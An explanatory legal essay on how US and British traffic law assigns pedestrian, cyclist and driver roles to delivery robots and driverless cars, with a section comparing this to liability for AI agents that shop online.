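# Giving machines human roles: traffic law and AI agents online

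## What legal categories do, and what AI agents are

Traffic law sorts street users into classes such as pedestrian, cyclist and driver, and gives each class different rights, duties and penalties. For most of their history, these classes contained only people. Several US states now give small delivery robots the rights and duties of pedestrians, and some treat the software that drives a driverless car as its driver. Software that browses, shops and writes messages online for someone raises a similar question about how to classify it. The law could treat its acts as the user's own, treat it as the user's legal representative or as something like an employee, or create a new class for it.

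### A category is a bundle of rules

*Micromobility Vehicles in the Park* (Smith, 2025), which surveys how US states classify scooters, bicycles and similar devices, describes such legal classifications as mostly "shortcuts for imposing substantive legal requirements". Once a state classes a device as a motor vehicle, its owner may have to register and insure it and its rider may need a licence, even if nobody wrote those rules with that device in mind. The shortcut can go wrong. Regulators in South Carolina once concluded informally that an e-scooter was a motor vehicle, so its owner had to register it, but that the state could not register it. On that view, nobody could lawfully ride one on a public road, or even over a crosswalk.

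Most of what a category carries answers a handful of practical questions: who may be where, who must yield, whom the state punishes, and who pays for an injury. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text that US states can adopt as their own law, is a convenient place to see this. In its 2000 edition, which NCUTCD (2021), a US committee on traffic control devices, reproduced in order to keep it up to date, a pedestrian is "any person afoot". A driver is "every person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle". A vehicle is more or less any device that can carry people or goods along a highway, except on rails, and "highway" means the full width of the public way, sidewalk included. Read literally, then, a knee-high robot taking somebody's groceries down the sidewalk is a vehicle, and the code bars people from driving vehicles on sidewalks unless the vehicle is human-powered or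 a motorized wheelchair. (The word "person" covers companies too. That leaves room for the odd figure of a corporation afoot, though the definitions give way where the context requires.)

A pedestrian must use the sidewalk where there is a usable one, has priority over cars in a crosswalk without working signals, and must yield when crossing anywhere else. Drivers must keep off the sidewalk and stop for a pedestrian in such a crosswalk, and a first conviction for reckless driving carries five to ninety days in jail, a fine, or both. The code has fewer rules about who pays for harm and leaves most of that question to ordinary civil law. An injured person who proves that a driver was speeding must still prove negligence, meaning that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

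### Right-of-way is a duty on somebody else

The code defines "right-of-way" as one road user's right to go first when two are approaching each other and may collide unless one lets the other through. This is narrower than the claim to a piece of road that the phrase suggests, and nobody has it on an empty street. The sections that apply it place a duty on the other party: the driver "shall yield". A pedestrian in a crosswalk has right-of-way only because the law requires the driver to wait. British official guidance avoids describing right-of-way as something a road user has. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* opens with the warning that its rules "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance", and that they advise people when to give way to others.

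A pedestrian who crosses in the middle of a block must yield to cars, but every driver still owes that person due care, and must take extra precautions on seeing a child or anyone "obviously confused, incapacitated or intoxicated". Even a pedestrian who has priority may not step off the curb into the path of a car that is too close to stop. So when a legislature gives a robot a pedestrian's right-of-way, it imposes a duty on human drivers to stop for the robot.

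### How drafters lend a role

Legislatures seldom write a complete set of rules for a new road user. Instead, they usually give it the rights and duties of an existing one. Under the Uniform Vehicle Code, a cyclist has "all of the rights and all of the duties" of the driver of any other vehicle, except where special bicycle rules apply and except for provisions "which by their nature can have no application." Nearly the same sentence gives people on horseback the role of motorist, and people in motorized wheelchairs the role of pedestrian. The exception for inapplicable provisions makes this workable, because courts can recognize them without a list. For example, a motorist who leaves a car unattended must stop the engine and take the key, which clearly can't apply to someone on horseback.

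Smith reports that Wisconsin applies the general formula to cyclists but requires e-scooter riders to obey only 58 listed sections or subsections of the rules of the road. Such a list is precise but tedious, and somebody has to keep it current. The formula is shorter, but it leaves police officers and judges with the hard task of deciding which rules cannot apply.

A borrowed role can also change with the place. Under the Uniform Vehicle Code, a person moving a human-powered vehicle has the rights and duties of a pedestrian on a sidewalk and those of a driver on the roadway. In all of these clauses, the role belongs to the person riding, propelling or operating the device, so the pedestrian is the wheelchair user rather than the wheelchair. A clause that gives the role to a machine with nobody in it uses almost the same wording, but for the first time it assigns the role to something other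 than a person.

### The bicycle in court

English judges treated the bicycle as a carriage without waiting for new legislation. In *Taylor v Goodwin* (1879), a cyclist challenged his conviction for riding at "a furious pace" under a section of the Highway Act 1835 on the furious driving of carriages. His side argued, with some force, that bicycles were unknown in 1835, that the Act was meant for animal-drawn carriages, that nobody speaks of "driving" a bicycle, and that if every apparatus that carries a man is a carriage, then wheeled skates are carriages too. The other side replied that the rider guides the machine and sets its pace, and that the case fell "clearly within the mischief of the Act", meaning the harm the Act aimed to prevent. Mr Justice Mellor agreed. He thought the word "carriage" was broad enough to cover a machine that carries whoever gets on it, and he compared the rider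 to an engine driver, who both guides and propels.

A writer in The Spectator that week called the decision fortunate, because otherwise Parliament would have had to pass an Act for "bicycles, tricycles, and the rest". Borrowing an existing category appeals because it avoids the need for a new law, but whether a bicycle counted as a carriage depended on the law being applied. A year later, in *Williams v Ellis* (1880), the court held that a bicycle was not a carriage for the purpose of road tolls. Hansard records that in 1885 the Home Secretary told the House of Commons he could not understand why a magistrate had dismissed a furious-cycling case for lack of jurisdiction, given the recent decision that a bicycle was a carriage. In 1950, *Corkery v Carpenter* held that a bicycle was a carriage under a law against being drunk in charge of one, because "it carries".

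The Segway, a two-wheeled electric machine ridden standing up, went through the same process faster. In *Coates v Crown Prosecution Service* (2011), an English court held that it was a carriage under the same 1835 Act and upheld a conviction for driving it on a footpath. Oregon treats the user of such a device as a cyclist on the roadway and a pedestrian on the sidewalk.

### Vehicles in the park

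Whether a machine is legally a carriage can depend on the rule as well as the machine, so the same machine can be a carriage in one case and not in another. The best-known argument in legal philosophy on this point concerns a made-up rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. H.L.A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, used it in a lecture at Harvard in 1957. Hart said the rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy automobiles. General words, he said, have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". A judge can simply apply the rule to cases in the core, but has to think about what the rule ought to cover when deciding cases in the penumbra.

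In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller replied by challenging the core. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule keeps it out. Fuller's other example is a statute that fines people for sleeping in a railway station. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, nods off sitting upright. Another settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he can fall asleep. Only the first man slept, yet the statute is plainly aimed at the second. Fuller argued that even the easy cases are easy because we already know roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out of the park whether the rule protects quiet or the safety of people out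 for a stroll.

Legal theorists still disagree about whether Hart or Fuller won the debate. A reviewer for Jotwell thought that most side with Hart, but had come to agree with Fuller. The disagreement may not matter much for new machines, such as a robot on a sidewalk, which is not a standard instance of a pedestrian. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) points out that Fuller presumably had little objection to the idea of a penumbra. Hart allowed judges something like a legislator's discretion there, while Fuller wanted purpose to guide them, but neither thought that the word alone could decide a doubtful case.

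So we have to ask what each pedestrian rule is for, and the answers differ. The duty to walk on the sidewalk keeps slow and fragile bodies away from fast cars, but a delivery robot, though slow, cannot be injured as a person can. The duty not to dart into traffic also protects drivers, so it suits a robot fully. Considering purpose lets us decide which rules should apply to robots, whereas classifying robots as pedestrians applies them all at once. Purpose does not always settle the question, though. *Williams v Ellis* depended on how the local turnpike Act defined a carriage, and a legislature can always write a definition to avoid a result it dislikes.

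### What borrowing saves, and what it assumes

Lawmakers borrow existing categories because it is quick and because courts have already settled disputes about what those categories cover. Courts decided long ago, for example, that a person on roller skates, stilts or crutches is still a pedestrian, and one such ruling, quoted in ADA Chronicles, also covers people who use wheelchairs. Borrowing also leaves the public with less to learn, since drivers who know to stop for whatever is in the crosswalk don't need a separate rule for robots.

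Giving a machine a human role is risky because the role's rules depend on traits the machine may lack. The Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to keep a "reasonable and prudent" speed, stop and listen at certain railroad crossings, and notice that a man on the curb is drunk, all of which take senses and judgment. Its penalties work only on someone who can be jailed or has money to pay a fine. The rule against stepping in front of a moving car hardly needs a penalty, since people know they are likely to get hurt if they break it. A machine that fears no injury and owns nothing takes on these duties without the motives that led people to fulfill them. The exception for rules that "by their nature" cannot apply may make this worse, because the machine can keep the role's priority while the checks on it lapse unnoticed. A legislature can fix this by naming an operator, a person or company that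 answers for the machine, but accountability then depends largely on the operator and less on the borrowed category.

### What an AI agent does when it buys something

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that "can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments". For example, an agent can book a flight on an airline's website, while a chatbot that suggests an itinerary leaves the booking to the user. Unlike older software, such as a program that sorts a list, an agent can also work from vague instructions.

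Suppose a user types a request for a dozen eggs. The program passes the request to a language model, along with a description of the available tools, such as one that opens web pages and one that clicks on things. The model produces a text command, such as one to search a grocery site for eggs. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next command. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes this as a loop in which each action may change the surroundings and so give the system something new to respond to. The loop continues as the AI agent chooses a carton and a delivery slot, then reaches the checkout, where it uses an account and a payment card that the user has given it access to. Some systems stop at checkout and ask the user to confirm.

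The user never mentioned a brand, a price limit or a delivery fee, so the AI agent decided all three. Riedl and Desai cite a real shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. The store received the order through a customer's login, and Chan and colleagues note that such actions are attributable to the user by default. The store may not know that software placed the order, which is one of the issues in the court dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

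### The people around it, and who might owe money

The user is the person who gives the instruction or holds the account. The developer built the AI agent, the deployer (perhaps the same company or the user's employer) put it to work, and the platform is the website it visits. Chan and colleagues point out that the AI agent is not a legal entity.

AI agents are constantly compared to people in two roles, employees and legal agents. An employee works for pay under an employer's direction. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control, and who can bind the principal to a deal. AI agents and legal agents are similar mostly in name. Computer scientists use "agent" for almost anything that senses and acts, while the legal relationship requires both parties to consent. Riedl and Desai stress that software, unlike a human agent, does not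 agree to be under anyone's control. They add that the law disciplines human agents with financial and even criminal penalties, which do not apply to a program.

If an AI agent sent to buy concert tickets overloads a small theatre's booking system and costs it a night's sales, the theatre can seek compensation in roughly three ways. It can allege negligence and try to show that the user, deployer or developer failed to take reasonable care, for example by setting no limit on repeated requests. It can allege product liability, under which makers and sellers are responsible for harm from a defective product, and argue that the software was defective. Or it can claim vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer pays when a courier drives carelessly on the job, however well the employer chose and trained the courier. Vicarious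 liability requires a wrong by someone the law can hold at fault. If an AI agent took the courier's place, a court would have to find a human who committed the wrong or judge the program's conduct as though it were a person's.

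## Delivery robots as pedestrians

Robots already do some of that courier's work on American sidewalks. A typical one is a box on wheels. Starship's carries about three bags of groceries or half a dozen pizzas, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. Statutes usually call such a machine a personal delivery device. Ordinary traffic codes would treat it as a vehicle and keep it off the sidewalk, so a legislature that wants it there has to reclassify it. Most of the statutes say in one sentence that it is not a vehicle, but deciding what it is instead is harder. Most states that have legislated start by treating it like a pedestrian, but they do so in different ways, and the differences determine whether a driver has to stop for it.

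### Pennsylvania makes the robot a pedestrian

Pennsylvania went furthest, rewriting the definition of "pedestrian" in its vehicle code through Act 106 of 2020. According to *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021), a bulletin from the state's transportation department (PennDOT), a pedestrian is now an individual on foot, an individual with a mobility-related disability using a wheelchair or similar device, or a personal delivery device, which may weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo. PennDOT concluded that such a robot is not a vehicle and so needs no title or registration.

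Because the definition of a pedestrian includes the robot, every rule about pedestrians applies to it unless another provision exempts it. Most of those rules are in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Special Vehicles and Pedestrians*, a chapter plainly written with people in mind. It confines dangerously drunk pedestrians to the sidewalk. It also requires a cyclist on the sidewalk to yield to "any pedestrian" and give an audible signal before passing one, which, read literally, includes a robot. The general penalty for a pedestrian who breaks the chapter's rules is a $5 fine, which would hardly deter a person and would have no deterrent effect on a machine.

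A separate set of operating rules, reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, makes the company and its human operators responsible for following the pedestrian rules, so that someone can be held in breach of them. It also reverses several of those rules for robots. A person must walk on the sidewalk if there is a usable one, but a robot must use the shoulder of the road and may use the sidewalk only if there is no usable shoulder. On a two-way road with neither, a person keeps left, facing traffic, while a robot travels in the same direction as the cars. A robot may go up to 12 miles per hour in a pedestrian area and 25 on the road, generally only on streets with a posted limit of 25 or less, and its operator needs a driver's licence.

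The pedestrian label also gives robots less protection than it seems to. Under Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania § 8519* (2026), state agencies and municipalities have no duty to make streets safe for delivery robots. Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania § 8522* (2026) makes the special rules for delivery robots, and local ordinances under them, the exclusive law on these machines, so it is open to argument how much of the general pedestrian chapter applies to robots. Drivers' duties toward pedestrians are probably the least affected, since they regulate drivers.

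### Florida and New Hampshire lend the role

Florida law still defines a pedestrian as "any person afoot," but *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (Florida Senate, 2025) gives a delivery robot "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian" while it is using a sidewalk or crosswalk. However, the robot must yield to pedestrians, must not unreasonably interfere with them or with traffic, and may enter the roadway only to use a crosswalk. The state's traffic definitions, also from the Florida Senate, cap its speed at 10 miles per hour and let the transportation department set its maximum weight. The legislature previously set that limit at 80 pounds without cargo, according to a Florida Senate bill analysis.

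This is the old formula for cyclists and people on horseback, applied to a machine with no rider. It has one practical advantage over Pennsylvania's method. Since a Florida robot never becomes a pedestrian, its duty to yield to "pedestrians" most naturally means yielding to people. In Pennsylvania, a robot counts as a pedestrian and must yield to "all pedestrians" in a pedestrian area, so when two robots meet on a sidewalk, the law, read literally, requires each to yield to the other. The same clause prevents a permanent stand-off, perhaps by luck, because it lets a robot steer safely around a pedestrian instead of yielding.

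In 2022, New Hampshire adopted almost the same sentence as Florida. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* adds speed limits of 10 miles per hour on sidewalks and 20 on roadways. But it gives robots the role of pedestrians only on sidewalks and crosswalks. It assigns no role to a robot traveling at 20 miles per hour along the edge of a road, leaving it unclear which rules apply there.

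### Duties without priority

In Washington, D.C., the Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives a robot a pedestrian's obligations and rights-of-way but requires it to yield the right-of-way "to traffic". Florida's code defines traffic as pedestrians, ridden or herded animals, vehicles and other conveyances using the street. If the word means much the same in Washington, the exception removes nearly all of the robot's priority. The robot would be left mostly with permission to use the sidewalk and crosswalk, and a pedestrian's obligations while there.

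Texas reaches a similar result more openly. The Texas Legislature's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* (2019) sets separate rules for robots and gives them no rights. A robot must follow the rules for pedestrians, unless a rule by its nature cannot apply to it, and must yield to all other traffic, including pedestrians. Only a business may operate one, and a human acting for the business must be able to monitor or take control of it. Under an older provision in the same chapter, a person operating a wheelchair is a pedestrian, whereas the robot is only a device that must follow pedestrian laws.

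Missouri's statute, also on Counsel Stack, gives a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk "all the responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian" and does not mention rights. Unlike Texas's, it contains no general duty to yield, so it is unclear whether a Missouri driver must stop for a robot in a crosswalk. A driver's lawyer would point out that the statute omits the word "rights". The robot company's lawyer could reply that a pedestrian's responsibilities make little sense without a pedestrian's priority, since there is no point in making a robot wait for the walk signal if drivers don't then have to yield to it. On a literal reading, the driver's argument looks stronger, because "rights and duties" is so common in traffic codes that the omission is unlikely to be accidental.

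### A pedestrian on the sidewalk and a cyclist on the road

The pedestrian's role fits robots less well as they move onto roads. Under a Tennessee law in force since July 1, 2026, a robot has the rights and duties of a pedestrian in pedestrian areas and those of a cyclist everywhere else, according to LegiList's *SB 1625* (2026). BillTrack50's *TN SB1625* (2026) lists the places it may go, which include parking lots, as well as bicycle lanes and road shoulders where the speed limit is 45 miles per hour or less. Outside pedestrian areas, it may travel at up to 20 miles per hour. PRIA's *Tennessee SB 1625* (2026) records votes for the bill of 31 to 1 in the Senate and 80 to 11 in the House.

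Louisiana did much the same in Act 437, which took effect on May 29, 2026 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest*, 2026). Until then, like Texas, it had required the robots to follow pedestrian rules but granted them no rights. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 606* (2026) replaced that clause, giving machines under 500 pounds the rights and duties of "a pedestrian or bicyclist in the same circumstances". A bill before the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) proposed a similar weight cap, with speed limits of 10 miles per hour in pedestrian areas and 20 elsewhere.

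Traffic laws that give one kind of road user the rights and duties of another traditionally exempt it only from rules that by their nature cannot apply. The new laws in Tennessee and Louisiana also excuse the robot from rules that would place an unreasonable burden on its operation. It is usually easy to tell when a rule cannot apply, but whether a burden is unreasonable depends on how much delay or expense someone thinks a delivery company should bear, and the company will make that judgment first. Louisiana's exception is more lopsided because it covers only duties, so the robot keeps every right of a pedestrian or cyclist but can shed some of the obligations. Both states limit the damage by also requiring the robot to yield to other traffic, so the rights it keeps do not amount to much at a crossing.

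The main provisions compare as follows. The entries for Tennessee combine the 2026 act with the earlier duties that it left in place.

| | Pennsylvania | Florida | Texas | Missouri | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Pedestrian by definition | Pedestrian's rights and duties on sidewalks and crosswalks | Separate code with pedestrian duties | Pedestrian's responsibilities on sidewalks and crosswalks | Pedestrian's role in pedestrian areas, cyclist's elsewhere |
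| Top speed | 12 mph in pedestrian areas, 25 on roads | 10 mph | 10 mph in pedestrian areas, 20 at the roadside | 10 mph on sidewalks and crosswalks | 10 mph in pedestrian areas, 20 elsewhere |
| Weight limit | 550 lb without cargo | Transportation department sets it | None in the code | None in the section | None listed |
| Must yield to | Pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas, or steer around them | Pedestrians on sidewalks and crosswalks | All other traffic | No special rule | All other traffic |
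| Human monitoring | Within 30 feet and in sight at first, remote later | Active control or monitoring | A person able to monitor or take control | No requirement | None listed |
| Identifying plate | Company name, number, telephone | Number, operator's name and contact details | Number, owner's name and contact details | Number and a means of identifying the operator | Number, owner's name and contact details |
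| Minimum insurance | $100,000 per incident | $100,000 for combined operations | $100,000 | $100,000 for combined operations | $100,000 for combined operations |

### Crossing on the walk signal

Suppose a delivery robot in Florida waits at a corner with working signals. The walk signal comes on and the robot starts across. A car on the parallel street turns right, toward the crosswalk. A woman in a wheelchair is crossing the other way, toward the curb ramp the robot has just left, and a cyclist is riding over the same crosswalk.

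The Florida Senate's *Pedestrians; traffic regulations* (2025) requires a driver at a signalled intersection to stop before the crosswalk, and stay stopped, for a pedestrian who is crossing with the signal and is on the driver's half of the road or close enough to be in danger. The lending clause extends this protection to the robot. The rule describes a pedestrian who "steps into" the crosswalk, but a court is unlikely to excuse a driver because the robot rolls instead of stepping. The robot, in turn, must not suddenly leave the curb and move into the path of a car that is too close to yield.

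The robot, in turn, has to let the woman in the wheelchair go first. She is not "afoot", but the *Florida Pedestrian Law Enforcement Guide* (2019), from the Miami-Dade TPO, the county's transportation planning body, explains that the definition of a pedestrian customarily includes wheelchair users. The Florida Senate's *Traffic regulations to assist mobility-impaired persons* (2025) also treats someone crossing in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, and requires an approaching driver to come to a full stop. That rule binds drivers of vehicles, so it doesn't cover the robot. The robot's duty to her comes entirely from the exception in its own section, without which the two would have equal rights in the crosswalk.

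The cyclist is the difficult case. If he were riding on the road and turning with the car, he would have a driver's duties and would have to stop for the robot. But he is on the crosswalk, where the text in Syfert's *Florida Statute 316.2065* (2026) gives him all the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that he must yield to "any pedestrian". The robot also has a pedestrian's rights and duties, and it too must yield to actual pedestrians. If those rights include the right to have others yield, the cyclist and the robot must each give way to the other. If "pedestrian" means only a person on foot or in a wheelchair, neither yielding rule applies. The better answer is that the robot waits, partly because it must not unreasonably interfere with traffic, which includes bicycles, and partly because only the cyclist can get hurt, but a cyclist at the crosswalk will not work through this reasoning.

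In Pennsylvania, the car must also wait. The state's crosswalk section applies only where signals are missing or out of order. At a working signal, separate rules apply, and they follow the usual American principle that drivers yield to pedestrians crossing on a walk signal. These rules cover the robot because it is a pedestrian by definition, so it doesn't need a separate clause giving it a pedestrian's rights.

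The woman in the wheelchair is a pedestrian under the same definition as the robot. The operating rules require the robot to yield to her or safely navigate around her. PennDOT's public guidance, *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, lists only the duty to yield, which is stricter than the statute. Under the statute, a robot up to 32 inches wide could pass her at 12 miles per hour, make her brake, and still comply if a court thought the manoeuvre was safe.

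Pennsylvania handles the cyclist better, because its rule names cyclists alongside pedestrians. The rule applies in a "pedestrian area", which includes a crosswalk under Justia's *Section 8511* (2020), so the robot yields to the cyclist or goes around him. The general chapter makes this slightly less clear, because a cyclist on the road owes pedestrians the same priority as a driver does, and a robot is a pedestrian. A cyclist turning through the crosswalk and the robot therefore owe each other priority, though the more specific rule about robots ought to prevail.

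In both states, then, the robot has priority over drivers but must yield to people who are walking or using a wheelchair. In Texas, a turning car would go first at the same crossing, because the robot must yield to all other traffic. Tennessee appears to have a similar rule. According to PRIA's summary, its act bars a robot from crosswalks unless it can recognize signals and yield to turning traffic and pedestrians. Treating robots as pedestrians was attractive partly because drivers would have nothing new to learn, and this variation between states seems to remove that advantage. The harm is small, however, because the Texas rule requires the extra caution from the robot, and a driver who stops for it out of habit loses only a few seconds.

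### Plates, insurance and the operator

Delivery robots go where pedestrians go, but almost every robot statute requires them to have an identifying number and insurance, much like cars. No state requires either of people on foot. These requirements do more than the pedestrian label to make somebody answerable. A passer-by who is knocked down by a person can usually ask who they are, and a plate is the nearest substitute when nobody is there to ask. Robots in Florida must show a unique number with the operator's name and contact details. In Pennsylvania, the plate must include a telephone number for reporting a violation, an accident or an insurance claim, according to Justia's *Section 8518* (2020).

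The insurance minimum is $100,000 in all five states in the table, but what it must cover varies. Pennsylvania requires that much for each incident. Florida requires it for damages from the "combined operations" of all the robots under a company's control, and Missouri's wording is similar. On a literal reading, a company with a thousand robots in Florida could meet the minimum with a single $100,000 policy, and two bad accidents in one year could exhaust it. Insurance also only provides money to pay a claim, and whether the company is liable is a separate question.

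Missouri's definition of an operator shows whom legislators meant to hold responsible. The operator is the company, or the person it has put in charge of the robot, that physically controls or monitors the robot's navigation and operation. The definition excludes anyone who requests or receives a delivery or "merely arranges for and dispatches" the robot. Suppose a customer orders noodles through a delivery app, the app sends a robot to the restaurant, and an employee of the robot company watches its progress on a screen. The robot company and its employee are operators, but the customer and the app company are not, unless the app company also controls or monitors the robot. Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas have similar exclusions.

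Excluding customers from the definition of an operator is sensible, since people don't expect to need insurance to have lunch delivered. Excluding dispatchers is more debatable, because a delivery platform profits from the trip and may decide when and where the robot goes. But the definition only determines who has an operator's duties under the statute. Its wording does not protect a dispatcher from an ordinary negligence claim for carelessly sending a robot into a flood.

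The definition also has a gap. An operator is whoever controls or monitors the robot, but Missouri's section does not require anyone to do either. It expressly covers machines that can navigate without a human watching. A company that let its robots run unsupervised could therefore argue that it had no operator, and so nobody with a duty to insure. A court would probably find a way around that argument. Florida avoids the problem by forbidding a robot to run unless its operator is actively controlling or monitoring it. Texas avoids it by making the business the operator whenever the robot is engaged, though only for judging compliance with traffic laws. If an employee takes the robot on an errand outside the job, the employee becomes the operator instead.

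Pennsylvania normally requires a company to start its delivery robots in a supervised phase, which the state does not require of human pedestrians. During this phase, which usually lasts 90 to 180 days, an operator stays within 30 feet of the robot and keeps it in sight. If the state's transportation department, PennDOT, is satisfied that the company's robots can operate safely, the company moves on to remote monitoring. In October 2025 PennDOT listed five authorizations, two for remote operation in Philadelphia and three for the supervised phase in Pittsburgh and State College.

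### Why legislators chose the pedestrian

The sponsor of Arizona's law, State Representative Kelly Townsend, warned against thinking of the robot as "a human with rights or something like that". In Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona law gives delivery robots same rights as pedestrians*, she explained that the status "causes them to have to obey the laws", so that they could not whiz out into the street or run into somebody. That is a good reason to give robots a pedestrian's duties, but it doesn't support giving them the rights. Texas makes robots obey the laws without giving them any priority, so its version would be enough if Townsend's aim was the whole purpose.

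A better argument for giving delivery robots pedestrian rights is that a robot that had to wait for every turning car might never cross a busy road, and a robot stuck on a corner gets in everyone's way. Right-of-way here helps organize traffic, and the robot benefits from it much as a tram does, without having to deserve it.

Companies have wanted permission to operate at least as much as priority. Ryan Tuohy of Starship told Axios that the company operated in the ten states, and Washington, D.C., that then explicitly allowed the robots, because it did not want to set a precedent of arriving without permission. Backers also promise faster deliveries and fewer idling vans. In *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2026), a piece for the think tank ITIF, Eli Clemens argues that sidewalk robots could cut costs and relieve delivery workers of demanding and sometimes dangerous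 work, but that state policy is holding them back, since most states have done nothing. He accepts that too many robots could cause injuries and crowding, but wants states to learn from real deployments instead of waiting for more research. His model is Beijing, which set up a pilot zone of 225 square kilometres, wrote much more detailed testing standards than most US states have considered, and subsidizes high-liability insurance for operators.

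Clemens also points out that because delivery robots run on pedestrian infrastructure, they fall outside federal motor vehicle safety law, and no national standard replaces it. He would like Congress to set one. The drawback of not classifying robots as vehicles is that it exempts them from vehicle safety rules as well as registration.

Some countries outside the United States also take the pedestrian approach. Japan and South Korea have reportedly applied pedestrian rules to delivery robots since 2023, while Estonia reportedly created a separate class for them. A separate class avoids the odder results of calling a machine a pedestrian, but lawmakers still have to decide where the robot may go and who yields to whom, and they may well copy much of this from the pedestrian rules.

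### Objections from people who use the sidewalk

Opposition has come largely from pedestrian and accessibility advocates and from labour unions such as the Teamsters, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*. The vote on Pennsylvania's law split mainly along party lines, and Democrats who opposed it called it a job killer. The National Association of City Transportation Officials, quoted in Axios, wanted the robots to be severely restricted by cities, "if not banned outright", arguing that fleets of them could make walking difficult and unpleasant. Some cities have since banned them.

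Much of this criticism is about the robots' size, speed and numbers. A moving object's energy is proportional to its weight and to the square of its speed. An empty robot at Pennsylvania's limits, 550 pounds and 12 miles per hour, therefore carries about ten times the energy of one at Florida's former limits of 80 pounds and 10 miles per hour, and about fifty times that of a 175-pound person walking at three. Both robots have a pedestrian's status, or something close to it. A legislature could lower the limits while keeping that status. It could also drop the status without tightening the limits; Texas, for example, has no weight limit at all. Critics who object to the word "pedestrian" may therefore be focusing on the less important part of the statute.

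Yielding rules do not really answer the objection from disabled people. Axios, citing Fast Company, reports that the University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship robots after a student who uses a wheelchair tweeted that one had partly blocked a curb ramp. Starship changed its software, and the university later resumed the tests. A robot stopped on a ramp may block a wheelchair user's only way off the road, even though a person on foot could step around it. Because the robot is not approaching anyone, it can do this without failing to yield in the usual sense.

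Several statutes do address this. Robots must not block public rights-of-way in Missouri, unreasonably obstruct other traffic in Texas, or unreasonably interfere with pedestrians in Florida. But a judge decides what is "unreasonable" afterwards, which is not much help to a person stuck in the road with the signal about to change. Washington's rule on breakdowns shows how easily drafters can overlook the problem. If a robot fails or loses its connection and the operator cannot take control, the robot must come to an "off-roadway stop", and the owner must promptly remove it. This keeps it out of the way of cars but allows it to stop on the sidewalk, or at the top of the curb ramp, until someone from the company collects it.

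## Driverless cars and the role of driver

Traffic law already treats a driverless car as a vehicle, so it needs no special clause to be on the road, and its owner must register and insure it. But most duties in traffic law fall on the driver. Drivers must keep to the speed limit, stop for people in crosswalks, hold a licence, accept tickets and stay at the scene of a crash, and a robotaxi may have nobody in it who can do any of this. The automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the car, can steer and brake but has no money to pay a fine.

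Some lawmakers have named the software as the driver. California fixed one specific problem, that its police had nobody to ticket. Britain has split the driver's role among different people and companies.

### What the 2016 letter to Google settled

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, wanted to build a car with no steering wheel or pedals. In November 2015 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, how federal equipment standards would apply to such a car. Those standards define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system" and set the position of mirrors, switches and warning lights in relation to that person. Google suggested that the agency could treat rules about the driver as inapplicable, count the software as the driver, or count whoever sat in the left front seat as the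 driver, even though that person could not drive.

NHTSA (2016) replied the following February that it would treat the software as the driver. Because no occupant could drive the car, the agency identified the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was in control of it.

Most of the letter is about how little follows from NHTSA's agreement that the software is the driver. Compliance still depended on the wording of standards written decades earlier. One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and NHTSA concluded that the design did not comply because the software had neither feet nor hands. Another requires the brake to be depressed before the car can shift out of park. Because that standard does not specify a foot, the agency thought software could in theory satisfy it.

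For a larger group of rules, compliance was hard to prove. Warning lights must be visible to the driver, but it is unclear what "visible" means for a computer that receives the same information electronically. Mirrors must give the driver certain views to the rear, and NHTSA had no test for whether sensors gave the software as much information as mirrors give a person. American manufacturers certify their own compliance and NHTSA checks it by testing, so the agency would not accept that Google's car complied with a rule it had no way to test. It suggested that Google apply for exemptions while it considered new rules. It also asked whether a car that no human can drive needs windshield wipers.

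Fuller's argument about purpose applies well here. A mirror rule exists so that whoever is driving knows what is behind the car, and calling the software a driver does not establish that it detects what is there. The letter also dealt only with how manufacturers build cars, and only with the design Google had described. Speeding tickets and driving licences are mostly matters for the states.

### Florida and Texas name the software

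At first, Florida treated a human as the operator of an autonomous vehicle. Under Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), the operator was the person who caused the technology to engage, even if that person was not in the vehicle. After a change in 2019, Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) deems the automated driving system to be the operator whenever it is engaged, unless the context requires otherwise.

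Under Florida Statutes' *Exemption* (2025), the state's chapter on driver licences does not apply to a fully autonomous vehicle running without a human operator, so the software does not need to pass a driving test. This is reasonable, since a test designed for new human drivers would reveal little about a robotaxi. But licensing also lets the state remove bad drivers from the road, and it cannot remove unlicensed software by revoking a licence. The section that makes the software the operator also does not name anyone to receive its tickets, so a police officer or a court has to work out from other provisions who should answer for a violation.

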